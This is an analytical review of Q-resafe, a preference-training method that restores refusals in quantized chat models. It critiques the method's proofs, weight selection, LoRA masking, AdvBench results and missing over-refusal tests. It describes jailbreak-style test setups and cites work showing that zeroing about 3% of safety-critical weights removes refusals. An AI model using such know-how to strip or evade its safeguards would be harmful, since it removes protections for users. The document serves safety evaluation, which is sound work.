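For each prompt, Q-resafe labels the full-precision model's answer as preferred and the quantized model's answer as dispreferred, so nobody has to judge the answers. If the full-precision model is unavailable, Chen and colleagues suggest using another well-aligned model, such as GPT or Claude. The quantized model would then also learn the substitute's style and its standards for what to refuse.

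Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) had already built pairs this way in *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment*. Their method, QDPO, was meant to restore conversational ability. In one example, they asked Mi:dm-7B, a Korean and English model, to explain the circle of fifths in music. After "The circle of fifths is a", the 16-bit model gave "musical" a probability of 46.1% and "visual" 14.9%. A 4-bit AWQ copy gave "musical" 17.4% and "visual" 32.4%, and went on to describe a circle divided into 360 degrees. In a 4-bit copy trained with QDPO, "musical" was again more likely than "visual", at 29.5% to 23.0%.

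Lee and colleagues also measured how much one such flipped token affects the rest of an answer. On 1,000 instructions, they found the first token at which a 4-bit copy departed from the original. They then continued the answer from there, taking the token, the stored intermediate results and the weights from either model, in all eight combinations. The flipped token changed the rest of the answer far more than the stored results or the weights did. Refusals also depend on their first words, so a flipped token can change them in the same way.

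To train Mi:dm-7B, Lee and colleagues collected response pairs on 50,000 English prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. GPT-4 then compared the 4-bit copies with the 16-bit original on MT-Bench. The copy made by plain rounding lost 69% of the comparisons, and the copy trained with QDPO lost 40%. QDPO raised the average score from 3.55 to 4.03, close to the original's 4.09.

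Like QDPO, Q-resafe labels the quantized model's answer as rejected even when the answer is good. QDPO scored 4.74 on writing tasks, below the 5.39 of an AWQ copy without this training. Lee and colleagues found that QDPO tended to fail where the quantized model had already answered well, and they suspect that training against good answers was the cause.

A pair teaches refusal directly only if one model refused the prompt and the other complied. Chen and colleagues write that the source of the prompts is "not very restrictive", and one of their sources is UltraChat, whose harmless dialogues are unlikely to make either model refuse. Training on those pairs can restore refusals only indirectly, by making the quantized model more like the original overall.

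The paper's appendix also describes two GPT-based programs that played a user and an assistant to generate training pairs, but it doesn't explain how those pairs relate to the ones made by the original and quantized models.

### Why should the original's answer count as better?

Lee and colleagues justify the automatic labels by proving that the full-precision model's most probable answer to a prompt is at least as likely to be preferred as the quantized model's.

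The proof starts from the DPO reward formula given earlier, with the quantized model π_q as the reference and the full-precision model π_fp as the best possible model. Putting that reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$p(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{fp}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{fp}}(y_2)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{q}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{q}}(y_2)}\right]\right).$$

The first logarithm can't be negative, because no answer is more probable than *y*₁ under the full-precision model. The second can't be positive, because no answer is more probable than *y*₂ under the quantized model. The bracket is therefore zero or more, and the preference probability is at least one half.

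The proof is valid, but its result depends mostly on the assumption that the full-precision model is the best possible model. Under that assumption, a better answer is one that the full-precision model is more likely to give than the quantized model is. The theorem therefore can't show that the full-precision model's answer is safer, or that a person would prefer it. If the full-precision model complies with a harmful request, training on that pair teaches the quantized model to comply too.

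The theorem also requires each model's single most probable answer. Chen and colleagues instead sample the answers at random according to each model's probabilities, so individual pairs can come out the wrong way round. Suppose the original refuses a certain harmful request 90% of the time and the quantized model refuses it 60% of the time:

| | Quantized model refuses | Quantized model complies |
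|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 54%: two refusals | 36%: refusal preferred |
| Original complies | 6%: compliance preferred | 4%: two compliant answers |

Pairs that favour refusal outnumber pairs that favour compliance by six to one. Their shares differ by 30 percentage points, the same as the difference between the two models' refusal rates, and the two differences are equal whatever those rates are. On average, sampled pairs therefore push the quantized model towards the original's behaviour, more strongly the further apart the two models are. More than half of the pairs in this example give no information about whether to refuse.

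The retraining can also make a quantized model less safe. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than its original, so pairs built on those prompts would mostly train it to comply more often.

### The quantized model as the reference

Q-resafe uses the DPO loss from the first section, with the unrepaired quantized model as the fixed reference. That model still does ordinary tasks well, so keeping the retrained model close to it is a simple way to preserve those abilities. Using this reference also means the program no longer needs the full-precision model once it has the pairs.

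Staying close to the reference model preserves the safety fault, because the reference is the quantized model that lost the refusals. Only the preference pairs counteract this. Because β is only 0.01, the model can move far from the reference.

How far it could move can be worked out for sampled pairs. For two answers *a* and *b*, the original produces *a* and the quantized model *b* with probability π_fp(*a*)π_q(*b*). The reverse happens with probability π_fp(*b*)π_q(*a*). DPO fits the odds between these two cases, so a model that could fit any probabilities, trained until the loss stopped falling, would end at

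$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{q}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{fp}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{q}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With β = 1, the endpoint of training is exactly the full-precision model. With a smaller β, training exaggerates every difference between the two models. In the example above, the full-precision model's odds of refusing are 9 to 1 and the quantized model's are 1.5 to 1. The odds at the endpoint would be 54 to 1 with β = 0.5 and about 90 million to 1 with β = 0.1. With β = 0.01, the model would in effect always refuse that request.

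In practice, training stops long before that. Chen and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.000005 and make a single pass over the harmless dialogues. At such a small β, however, the amount of training limits the change more than the penalty does. Too much training could push the model past the original, exaggerating differences in length or tone as well as in refusal.

Other researchers have used much larger values of β. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a repair that uses DPO to train a short prefix of about 50 tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Of the values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, 0.3 gave the best balance between safety and fluency, halving toxicity with a modest loss of fluency. The best value may well differ for Q-resafe, which changes the weights themselves, but Chen and colleagues report no comparison of different values.

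### Scoring the weights

Q-resafe decides which weights to update with the SNIP score, a rule that researchers first used for pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let the loss be −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which is low when the model finds the answer probable. The score of a weight *w* is

$$I(w)=\left|\,w\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\,\right|,$$

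averaged over the calibration data. The derivative tells how fast the loss changes as the weight changes, and setting the weight to zero changes it by −*w*. The product therefore estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were deleted.

Take two of the quantized weights from the first section, 0.05 (which was 0.07 before rounding) and 0.45 (which rounding left unchanged), and suppose that *y* is a refusal:

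| Quantized weight | Gradient | SNIP score | Rounding error | Estimated effect of rounding on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.015 | −0.02 | +0.006 |
| 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |

If the program can select only one of the two weights, it selects 0.45. The loss is three times as sensitive to the other weight, but 0.45 is nine times as large. Deleting the 0.45 weight would raise the loss by about 0.045, making the refusal about 4% less probable.

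SNIP estimates the effect of deleting a weight, but a repair has to undo the effect of rounding it, so the score doesn't identify which weights caused the damage when rounded. In the example, rounding harmed the refusal only through the weight 0.05, but the rule selects 0.45. Training may still compensate by adjusting 0.45.

Weights that rounding has set to exactly zero always come last in the ranking, even if losing them weakened the refusals. Chen and colleagues compute the averaged score by multiplying each quantized weight by a gradient, so a zero weight scores zero.

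The absolute value also discards the direction of the effect. If the gradient of the weight 0.45 were +0.10 instead of −0.10, deleting the weight would make the refusal more probable, but its score would be the same.

### Does a high score mean that a weight matters for safety?

A SNIP score measures how much a weight matters for producing certain answers, so whether it measures importance for safety depends on the answers used to calculate it.

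Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, applied the same formula to the chat versions of Llama 2. They computed the safety scores only on refusals, which they collected by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat 420 harmful requests from AdvBench. A weight needed for writing any grammatical sentence would also rank high on refusals, so they computed a second set of scores on ordinary instructions and answers and excluded every weight that ranked high on both.

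The weights left after the subtraction made up about 3% of the model. When Wei and colleagues set such weights to zero, the attack success rate rose from 0 to over 90%, while utility fell only slightly. Selecting the top-scoring weights without the subtraction isolated safety-related weights less well.

Q-resafe omits the subtraction. It scores the weights on the same calibration prompts that supply the preference pairs, and these prompts can be harmless dialogues. According to the appendix, Chen and colleagues used Alpaca-Cleaned, a general instruction dataset, to better identify safety-critical weights. Wei and colleagues had filtered safety-related material out of the same dataset and used the rest for the opposite purpose, as a sample of ordinary behaviour. Scores computed on such text would mostly pick out weights that matter for answering in general.

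The program also selects a large share of the weights, 60% by default (τ = 0.6), although Chen and colleagues set out to change only "the most essential portion". In a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 4.2 billion. The share is 20 times the one that Wei and colleagues isolated. Smaller selections restored less safety in Chen and colleagues' tests. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* describes a more selective method that makes unsafe models safer by updating only a few weights. In ordinary dense models, many of those weights are in the middle layers.

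The comparison with 3% needs care because Wei and colleagues looked for weights whose removal breaks safety, and a repair may need to change more weights than an attacker would need to destroy. They also found that freezing the safety-critical weights did little to stop harmful fine-tuning, possibly because training created new pathways around them. If training can remove refusals through other weights, perhaps it can also restore them through other weights, and exactly which weights are selected would then matter less.

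Researchers still dispute whether changes for safety can be separated from changes for ability. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for repairing models that lost refusals in fine-tuning, cites evidence that the two aren't linearly separable. It also warns that a repair targeting fewer weights depends more on having located safety correctly. Q-resafe selects 60% of the weights, which reduces this dependence but gives up much of the protection for the model's abilities that a narrow selection was supposed to provide.

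### From a mask on the weights to masks on the update

The program records its selection in a mask, *M*_Q, a matrix with a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for every other. Chen and colleagues write the LoRA update as *AB*, with a tall matrix *A* and a wide matrix *B*, the reverse of the order used in the first section. Their objective allows only models of the form

$$Q=Q^0+\mathrm{Quant}(M_Q\odot AB),$$

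where *Q*⁰ holds the original quantized weights, ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and Quant rounds to the low-bit format. Under this formula, the update to every unselected weight is zero.

The algorithm works differently. A function called MapMask turns *M*_Q into two separate masks, *M*_A and *M*_B, and each training step changes only the entries that those masks select:

$$A^{t+1}=A^t-\eta\,M_A\odot\nabla_A\mathcal{L},\qquad B^{t+1}=B^t-\eta\,M_B\odot\nabla_B\mathcal{L},$$

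where η is the learning rate. The last line then computes *Q*⁰ + Quant(*AB*) with no mask on the product.

The paper never defines MapMask, and in general no such function can do what the objective requires. Each entry of *AB* combines a whole row of *A* with a whole column of *B*, so changing one number in *A* affects a whole row of the product. A case of rank 1 makes this plain:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

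Suppose the program has selected only the top-left weight. Raising the first entry of *A* from 1 to 2 changes that weight, but also the top-right one. Raising the first entry of *B* instead would change the top-left and bottom-left weights.

A natural mapping would train a row of *A* if the matching row of *M*_Q contains any selected weight, and a column of *B* if the matching column does. With 60% of the weights selected, almost every row and column of a large matrix would contain one, so both masks would be almost all ones and the training would be ordinary LoRA. A stricter mapping could train only the rows and columns with the most selected weights, but it would still change some unselected weights and leave some selected weights unchanged.

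The objective and the algorithm therefore describe two different methods. Applying *M*_Q to the product before rounding would make them agree with almost no overhead. To find out which version produced the published results, a reader has to check the code that Chen and colleagues released, starting with the part for quantization with fine-tuning.

### Choosing the weights again

Each weight's influence changes as the model changes, so the algorithm recomputes the scores and masks every *K* steps (1,000 by default). An entry of *A* or *B* that drops out of the selection keeps the value it has reached, so the part of the model that training has altered can grow beyond 60% over several rounds.

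In some of the experiments, the program can't have selected more than once. Chen and colleagues trained on at most 100 directly harmful examples, for five passes. Even with one example per training step, that makes at most 500 steps, and a second selection requires 1,000. A run on a large set of dialogues could include many selections, but the number depends on the batch size and the total number of steps, and the paper gives neither.

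### Rounding the update and adding it

A single training step changes *A* and *B* far too little to move a weight to another point on a 4-bit grid, so the program has to keep both matrices in higher precision during training to let small changes add up. At every step it rounds their whole product again and adds it to the same starting weights, *Q*⁰, which also keeps rounding errors from accumulating.

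Chen and colleagues don't explain how they calculate gradients through the rounding. Lee and colleagues faced the same problem in QDPO and used the straight-through estimator, which calculates the gradient at the rounded weights and applies it to the unrounded ones. Q-resafe needs this or a similar approximation.

The phrase "the same low-precision data format" doesn't specify which grid the update uses. If the update shares the grid of the original weights, rounding removes small corrections, as in the earlier example of a weight moved from 0.05 to 0.07. If the update instead had its own scale, with points 0.01 apart, it could represent the 0.02 correction. But the repaired weight would then be 0.07, which isn't on the original grid, so the program would have to either store the update separately, which takes extra memory, or round the sum again and lose the correction.

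### A rank of 128 or 2,048?

The paper's main text gives a default LoRA rank of 2,048, but its appendix lists 128, together with the β of 0.01 and an α of 256.

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of 128 means training 128 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 1,048,576 numbers, or 6.25% as many as the matrix contains. A rank of 2,048 means training 16,777,216 numbers, as many as the matrix contains, so LoRA no longer reduces the number to train. The higher rank also conflicts with the paper's notation, in which the rank is much smaller than either side of the matrix.

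The rank also affects the strength of the update, because LoRA multiplies the product of its two matrices by α/*r*. This factor is 2 for the values in the appendix. With the same α and a rank of 2,048, it would be 0.125, so the same product would change the weights one-sixteenth as much. Chen and colleagues' formulas leave this factor out, and the main text gives no α for the higher rank.

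## Did the retraining restore safety?

In Chen and colleagues' own tests, Q-resafe made quantized models much safer. After training on harmless dialogues, a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled 1.8% of harmful requests, close to the original model's 0.3%. After training on small sets of harmful requests, it still fulfilled about 14%. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests, and no other group appears to have published a replication.

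### Results at 4 and 8 bits

Chen and colleagues repaired copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct and tested them on AdvBench requests. In most tests, an instruction placed before each request told the model to "always execute users' instructions", which makes refusing harder. The training data were of three kinds:

- harmless dialogues from UltraChat
- ten role-play examples that teach the model to obey every instruction
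- 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests from AdvBench

The table compares Q-resafe's attack success rates (ASRs) with those of 4-bit copies that AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA fine-tuned on the same data.

| Training data | Model | 16-bit original, no extra training | Quantizers' own fine-tuning, 4-bit | Q-resafe, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogues | Llama-2 | 0.3% | 16.9–42.5% | 1.8% |
| Harmless dialogues | Gemma | 9.2% | 20.7–39.1% | 10.1% |
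| Role-play, ten passes | Llama-2 | 0.3% | 75.5–83.4% | 13.6% |
| Role-play, ten passes | Gemma | 9.2% | 68.4–69.9% | 14.7% |
| Harmful requests | Llama-2 | 0.3% | 71.2–95.7% | 13.5–14.1% |
| Harmful requests | Gemma | 9.2% | 52.9–75.9% | 10.4–11.0% |

At 8 bits the repaired copies were slightly safer. After training on dialogues, Llama-2 had an ASR of 1.6% and Gemma 9.8%.

Repair with harmless dialogues brought ASR close to the original's. On AdvBench's 520 requests, the repaired Llama-2 fulfilled about nine (1.8%) and the original about two (0.3%). If the two models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Gemma's rise of 0.9 points is about five requests, which could easily be chance.

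The other Llama-2 results are too large to be due to chance, since an ASR of 14% means about 70 fulfilled requests. The role-play figures are also hard to compare with the original model's. Chen and colleagues tested those copies with a harsher instruction that demanded absolute obedience, and they don't report how the untrained original behaved under it.

Chen and colleagues write on their project page that Q-resafe restores safety "to near original levels", which fits the results with harmless dialogues. They also write that compressed models stay as safe as before "even under tough conditions", but the results for Llama-2 after training on harmful requests don't fit that claim.

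### Fewer bits and other formats

Q-resafe left more harmful behaviour in place at lower precision. Llama-2's ASR after the repair was 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. With the four ordinary quantizers, it was 25.4 to 67.3% at 3 bits and 36.9 to 82.0% at 2 bits. Chen and colleagues report no utility scores for the 3-bit and 2-bit repairs, so it's unclear whether those copies could still do ordinary tasks.

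They also repaired copies in three formats from bitsandbytes, a widely used quantization library. The ASR fell from 19.2% to 5.2% with LLM.int8(), from 23.9% to 5.5% with NF4, and from 35.2% to 6.0% with FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. All three repaired rates are still far above 0.3%, although the original has no score from the same test.

The LLM.int8() results are puzzling because this 8-bit copy was less safe after repair than the main 4-bit copy, at 5.2% against 1.8%. Its rate before repair, 19.2%, is also unusually high. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested LLM.int8() on eight models with fewer than two billion weights, using the same 520 AdvBench requests, and found that harmful compliance fell after quantization by an estimated 1.0 point on average. Small models may respond differently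 from Llama-2, but something in Chen and colleagues' setup other than 8-bit rounding may also have weakened the refusals that Q-resafe then restored.

### Did Q-resafe withstand harmful data?

In the tests with harmful requests, which Chen and colleagues present as a harder challenge, Q-resafe and the ordinary quantizers probably learned from different answers. The ordinary quantizers' fine-tuning used harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Q-resafe's algorithm takes only the requests and treats the original model's answers as the preferred ones, which for Llama-2 would nearly all be refusals.

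The comparison therefore doesn't show that Q-resafe can learn from harmful answers without becoming harmful. Comparing it with the 16-bit model's 50.0% after ten harmful examples doesn't show this either, because that model also learned from the harmful answers.

Chen and colleagues don't specify which copy they applied Q-resafe to, so it is unclear how much it improved safety. If the copy had already been trained on harmful answers, the ASR fell from at least 71% to about 14%. If it was an ordinary 4-bit copy, such as the AWQ copy with an ASR of 17.4%, the ASR fell only slightly.

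More training didn't help. Llama-2's attack success rate (ASR) was 13.5% after retraining on 10 harmful requests, 13.9% with 50 and 14.1% with 100. In the role-play test, it was 12.2% after three passes through the data and 13.6% after ten. These increases could be due to chance, but training on refusals should have lowered the ASR. The dialogue set may have worked better because it was much larger.

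The training and test requests may also overlap, because both come from AdvBench. Chen and colleagues don't mention removing the training requests from the test. With 100 training requests, up to 19% of the test would repeat them, which would favour a model that had learned to refuse those requests. The result with harmless dialogues doesn't have this problem.

### Preference training or the choice of weights?

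Preference training accounts for most of the gain in safety. Chen and colleagues compared Q-resafe with ordinary DPO and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains only on the preferred answers. All three used the Alpaca instruction dataset.

| Starting copy, 4-bit | SFT | Ordinary DPO | Q-resafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT | 12.4% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| QLoRA | 26.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

DPO without selecting weights restored as much safety as Q-resafe did. Training against the quantized model's own answers was much more effective than only imitating the preferred answers.

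Chen and colleagues also varied the share of weights that Q-resafe updates, using UltraChat dialogues:

| Share of weights updated | ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 7.2 |
| 60% (default) | 1.8% | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 |
| 0% | 42.2% | 6.4 |

The last row, at 0%, shows the model with no repair. Chen and colleagues describe it as a test without identifying safety-critical weights, and take its high ASR as evidence that identification is essential. But the row without selection is the 100% row, where every weight can be trained, and it has the lowest ASR. Training the top 20% of weights achieves most of the improvement, lowering ASR from 42.2% to 13.9%, but a random 20% might do the same, and they report no test with randomly chosen weights.

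MT-Bench scores rose as Q-resafe changed more weights, even though the method restricts its updates to protect ordinary abilities. On these figures, the restriction benefits neither safety nor utility, but it does reduce the computation needed for training.

### Why did MT-Bench rise above the original?

MT-Bench consists of 160 questions in two-turn conversations. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the tested model's answers to 805 single questions with those of an older OpenAI model, and the score is how often the tested model wins.

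| Version | Llama-2, MT-Bench | Llama-2, AlpacaEval | Gemma, MT-Bench | Gemma, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 6.65 | 71.37% | 6.25 | 66.53% |
| Q-resafe, 4-bit, dialogues | 7.14 | 69.70% | 6.75 | 66.32% |
| Q-resafe, 8-bit, dialogues | 7.29 | 70.84% | 6.82 | 66.40% |
| Q-resafe, 4-bit, role-play | 6.63 | 67.88% | 6.19 | 63.85% |
| Q-resafe, 4-bit, 100 harmful requests | 6.59 | 68.51% | 6.21 | 63.77% |

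The 4-bit repairs lower AlpacaEval scores by 0.2 to 3.5 points. MT-Bench scores barely change after training on the two small datasets, but they rise by half a point after training on dialogues. That rise puts the score above the original model's, which copying the original more closely can't explain.

One possible cause is the GPT-based programs that generated training pairs. Training on their answers could improve the model or teach it a style that GPT-4 scores highly. Another possible cause is the very small β, which can push a model past the original in style as well as in refusals.

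Neither cause explains why AlpacaEval scores, which came from the same judge, did not rise too. Practice with dialogues may help more on MT-Bench, where every conversation includes a follow-up question. But dialogues alone can't explain the rise, because Llama-2 scored only 6.40 to 6.71 after the quantizers' own fine-tuning on UltraChat dialogues. The rise seems to require both dialogues and preference training.

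The safety and utility scores may come from different models. In the appendix, Chen and colleagues write that they trained the dialogue-tuned models further on 100 harmful examples before measuring utility. If they did this for Q-resafe, the model that scored 7.14 was not the one with an ASR of 1.8%. However, their test with different shares of weights also gives 7.1 at the default setting, and they mention no extra training there, so the rise in utility probably doesn't depend on that step.

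### Figures that don't fit together

The ASR for 4-bit AWQ is 42.4% in the main comparison, which used altered sampling, and 17.4% in the comparison of bit widths. The appendix makes these results more confusing. It describes a version of the altered-sampling test in which the model answers each request 49 times and GPT-4 picks the highest-scoring answer, but Chen and colleagues don't explain whether a high score means a good answer or a harmful one. Their results table lists each sampling setting separately.

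The discrepancy changes the apparent size of the repair. A final ASR of 1.8% is about 41 points below 42.4% but only about 16 below 17.4%. The 17.4% figure is the fairer comparison for AWQ because it appears in the same table as the 1.8%. But Q-resafe may not have started from an AWQ copy. In the test with different shares of weights, the unrepaired copy had an ASR of 42.2% and an MT-Bench score of 6.4, close to the QLoRA copy's results.

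Some figures in the text also differ from those in the tables. After training on harmful data, LLM-QAT's ASR for Llama-2 is 83.7% in the text and 71.2% in the main table. For Gemma, the figures are 67.5% and 52.9%. Q-resafe's ASR is far lower than either set.

The lowest rates also don't fit a single pass over 520 requests. One fulfilled request would give an ASR of 0.2% and two would give 0.4%, so 0.3% isn't possible. Nor are 1.6% and 1.8%, since eight, nine and ten fulfilled requests would give 1.5%, 1.7% and 1.9%. The figures may be averages over several runs, or the number of requests may have differed. Chen and colleagues don't report the number of runs or margins of error, so the difference between 0.3% and 1.8% is uncertain.

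### Apologies and over-refusal

The string match was checked against HarmBench's classifier and GPT-4 only on unrepaired copies. A repaired copy has learned to begin its answers as the original model does, often with an apology, so the string match may miss more of its harmful answers.

Abbas and colleagues explain that a classification error equally common in both models can shrink the measured difference between them, but an error must be more common in one model to create a false difference. In the small models they tested, a keyword detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals after 4-bit quantization. Using human labels, they estimated that 2.6 points of this were harmful compliance, 1.0 point was harmless answers that weren't refusals, and 1.1 points were detector error.

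Detector error probably does not explain the whole effect of Q-resafe. For this error alone to bring Llama-2 from 16.9% down to 1.8%, about one answer in seven would have to apologise and then comply. But even a few such answers would matter to the claim that a model has returned to 0.3%.

A larger gap is that Chen and colleagues report no test for over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. ASR can't detect this, because a model that refused every request would have a perfect ASR of 0%. The utility scores rule out such a model, but MT-Bench and AlpacaEval contain mostly ordinary questions, so they could miss refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) notes that safety training often increases over-refusal. Two suitable tests are XSTest, which includes 250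 safe requests, and FalseReject, which consists of harmless requests that look malicious.

Quantization itself can raise or lower over-refusal. Abbas and colleagues found that NF4 quantization raised it by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and lowered it by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the average over eight models rose by half a point. A developer therefore needs to compare the repaired copy with both the original model and the unrepaired quantized copy.

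### Replications and later comparisons

Chen and colleagues have released code for both the trained and the untrained version of Q-resafe, but later researchers have mostly cited the method without testing it. Wee and colleagues criticise Q-resafe but compare their own method with ordinary quantizers. Abbas and colleagues chose AdvBench partly because Chen and colleagues had used it, but tested only unrepaired models.

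In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct comparison with Q-resafe. They also restored safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested it on part of AdvBench, but their main comparison covers four other defences instead. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they report the effect of harmless fine-tuning without quantization. After training on Alpaca, the unquantized model gave harmful answers to 3.07% of requests, compared with 16.9 to 42.5% for quantized copies trained on UltraChat. Harmless training therefore doesn't always do that much damage, but the datasets and scoring differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of quantization.

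### Designing a better test

A better test would give the same prompts to four models: the 16-bit original, the unrepaired 4-bit copy, the repaired copy and, as in Kaya's paired design, an 8-bit copy as a control. The 8-bit copy should keep its activations in 16 bits. LLM.int8() rounds activations too, so an answer can depend on which other prompts are in the same batch. When Abbas and colleagues rearranged the batches for Gemma-3-1B, the refusal label changed on 50 of the 520 AdvBench requests at 8 bits, compared with 7 at 16 bits.

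A test shows that safety is restored only if it rules out a meaningful difference from the original model. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small test could miss one. Kaya counts two models as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lies within five points of zero. That margin is too wide for Llama-2 on AdvBench, where a repaired copy with an ASR of 3% could pass even though it is ten times as likely as the original to fulfil a harmful request. A narrower margin needs more prompts. If the two models' labels differ on 10% of prompts, 520 prompts give a 90% interval of about ±2.3 points, and narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 2,700.

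The harmful prompts should include some that the original model often fulfils. AdvBench can't show whether a repair made Llama-2 refuse more than the original, because the original already refuses almost all of its prompts. The harmless prompts should include plainly worded requests and ones written like jailbreaks, since the two can give different results. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B refused the jailbreak-style harmless requests 8.6 percentage points less often than the original, but refused the plain ones slightly more often.

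Human judges can check a subset of the answers instead of reading them all. Kaya labelled every pair of answers where the automatic judge had given the two models different labels, plus 25 random pairs from each of the two groups where the labels agreed. The random pairs show how often the judge makes the same mistake on both models.

Llama-2 dates from 2023 and Gemma-7B from 2024, so the test should also use current models. It should run the training for each repair several times and use 4-bit copies from more than one quantizer, since quantizers differ in their rounding errors. Kaya's copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B would be useful test cases, because a method that restores the original's behaviour should make the Qwen copy refuse more and the Llama copy refuse less.

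## How much data and computing does the tuning need?

According to Chen and colleagues, Q-resafe repairs a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat in 1.2 GPU-hours (one graphics card working for 1.2 hours), and nobody has to label any answers. That is little computing time for a model of this size. But the paper doesn't give the number of training prompts, and the 1.2 hours isn't consistent with either of the dataset sizes it mentions. Other researchers have proposed repairs that need far less, in one case a single training example. They tested these on models damaged by fine-tuning or pruning, so it is unclear how well the repairs would undo damage from rounding alone.

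### What the developer has to supply

Q-resafe needs a set of prompts, two answers to each, one of them preferred, and enough computing to train on them. The preferred answers normally come from the 16-bit original. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the original takes up 12.6 GB, while the 4-bit copies take up 2.8 to 3.5 GB. Someone who quantized the model because the original didn't fit on their GPU can't generate the preferred answers on that GPU. But they only need the original once, so they could rent a larger one to run it.

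Training also takes much more memory than running the 4-bit copy. If LoRA covers all the large matrices of Llama-2-7B, a rank of 128 means training about 320 million numbers. The usual optimiser, Adam, needs about 16 bytes for each, or 5.1 GB. At a rank of 2,048, the other value in the paper, the same calculation gives 82 GB. Chen and colleagues used four 40 GB A100 cards, which together could hold either amount. The reference model takes no extra memory, because switching off the LoRA update restores the unrepaired model.

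Choosing the weights by SNIP score also requires calculating a gradient for each of some 6.5 billion weights. Ordinary LoRA training passes gradients through the frozen weights but doesn't calculate these individual gradients. A program can work through the layers one at a time and keep only the scores, but the software must support training on the quantized format as well as running it.

### Are the data curated?

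Wee and colleagues object that Q-resafe requires "additional curated data", while Chen and colleagues stress that it needs no manual preference labels. Both are right, because the curation consists of choosing the prompts and the teacher.

The prompts came from UltraChat, Alpaca and AdvBench, existing datasets that other people had written or had generated and filtered. Llama-2's attack success rate (ASR) was 1.8% after repair with harmless dialogues, compared with about 14% after repair with harmful requests. The repair also depends on human judgement because Llama-2's developers had trained the teacher on human preferences.

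With a less cautious teacher, a developer would have to check the pairs as well. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested unmodified models on the 330 requests of HEx-PHI and measured an ASR of 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 23.6% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. If Mistral were the teacher, nearly a quarter of the pairs built on such requests would have a harmful answer marked as preferred. A classifier could remove those pairs automatically, but the developer would have to run another model, and it would make some mistakes.

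### GPU-hours compared with ordinary tuning

Chen and colleagues timed the three kinds of training that they compared on Alpaca, each with two passes over the data. Q-resafe and ordinary DPO had brought the ASR down to about 2%, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had left it at 12.4% or more. The table gives the GPU-hours for each 4-bit starting copy:

| Training | QLoRA copy | LLM-QAT copy |
|---|---|---|
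| SFT | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| DPO | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| Q-resafe | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Q-resafe took about a third as long as DPO on the QLoRA copy and an eighth as long on the LLM-QAT copy. The larger saving probably came mostly from switching to LoRA rather than from targeting safety-critical weights. This assumes that the DPO run trained all of the model's weights, as LLM-QAT does.

In the table, DPO takes only 12 to 14% longer than SFT, which is odd because it should take two to three times as much arithmetic. It processes two answers per prompt instead of one and also needs the reference model's probabilities. Shorter answers or a large fixed overhead might explain the small difference, but Chen and colleagues don't break the times down.

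### Does training fewer weights save time?

Chen and colleagues also timed Q-resafe with different shares of the weights selected for training, a setting they call τ:

| Share of weights trained (τ) | GPU-hours | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 | 1.6% |
| 80% | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 60% (default) | 1.2 | 1.8% |
| 40% | 0.8 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 13.9% |

Going from 20% to 40% takes 0.3 hours more and lowers the ASR by 8.4 points. The next 0.4 hours lower it by 3.7 points. Raising the default to 100% takes another 0.9 hours and lowers the ASR by only 0.2 points, though it also raises the MT-Bench score from 7.1 to 7.3. For a 7B model, those 0.9 hours would cost a few dollars on a rented GPU. If time grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same step would take about nine GPU-hours on a model ten times the size.

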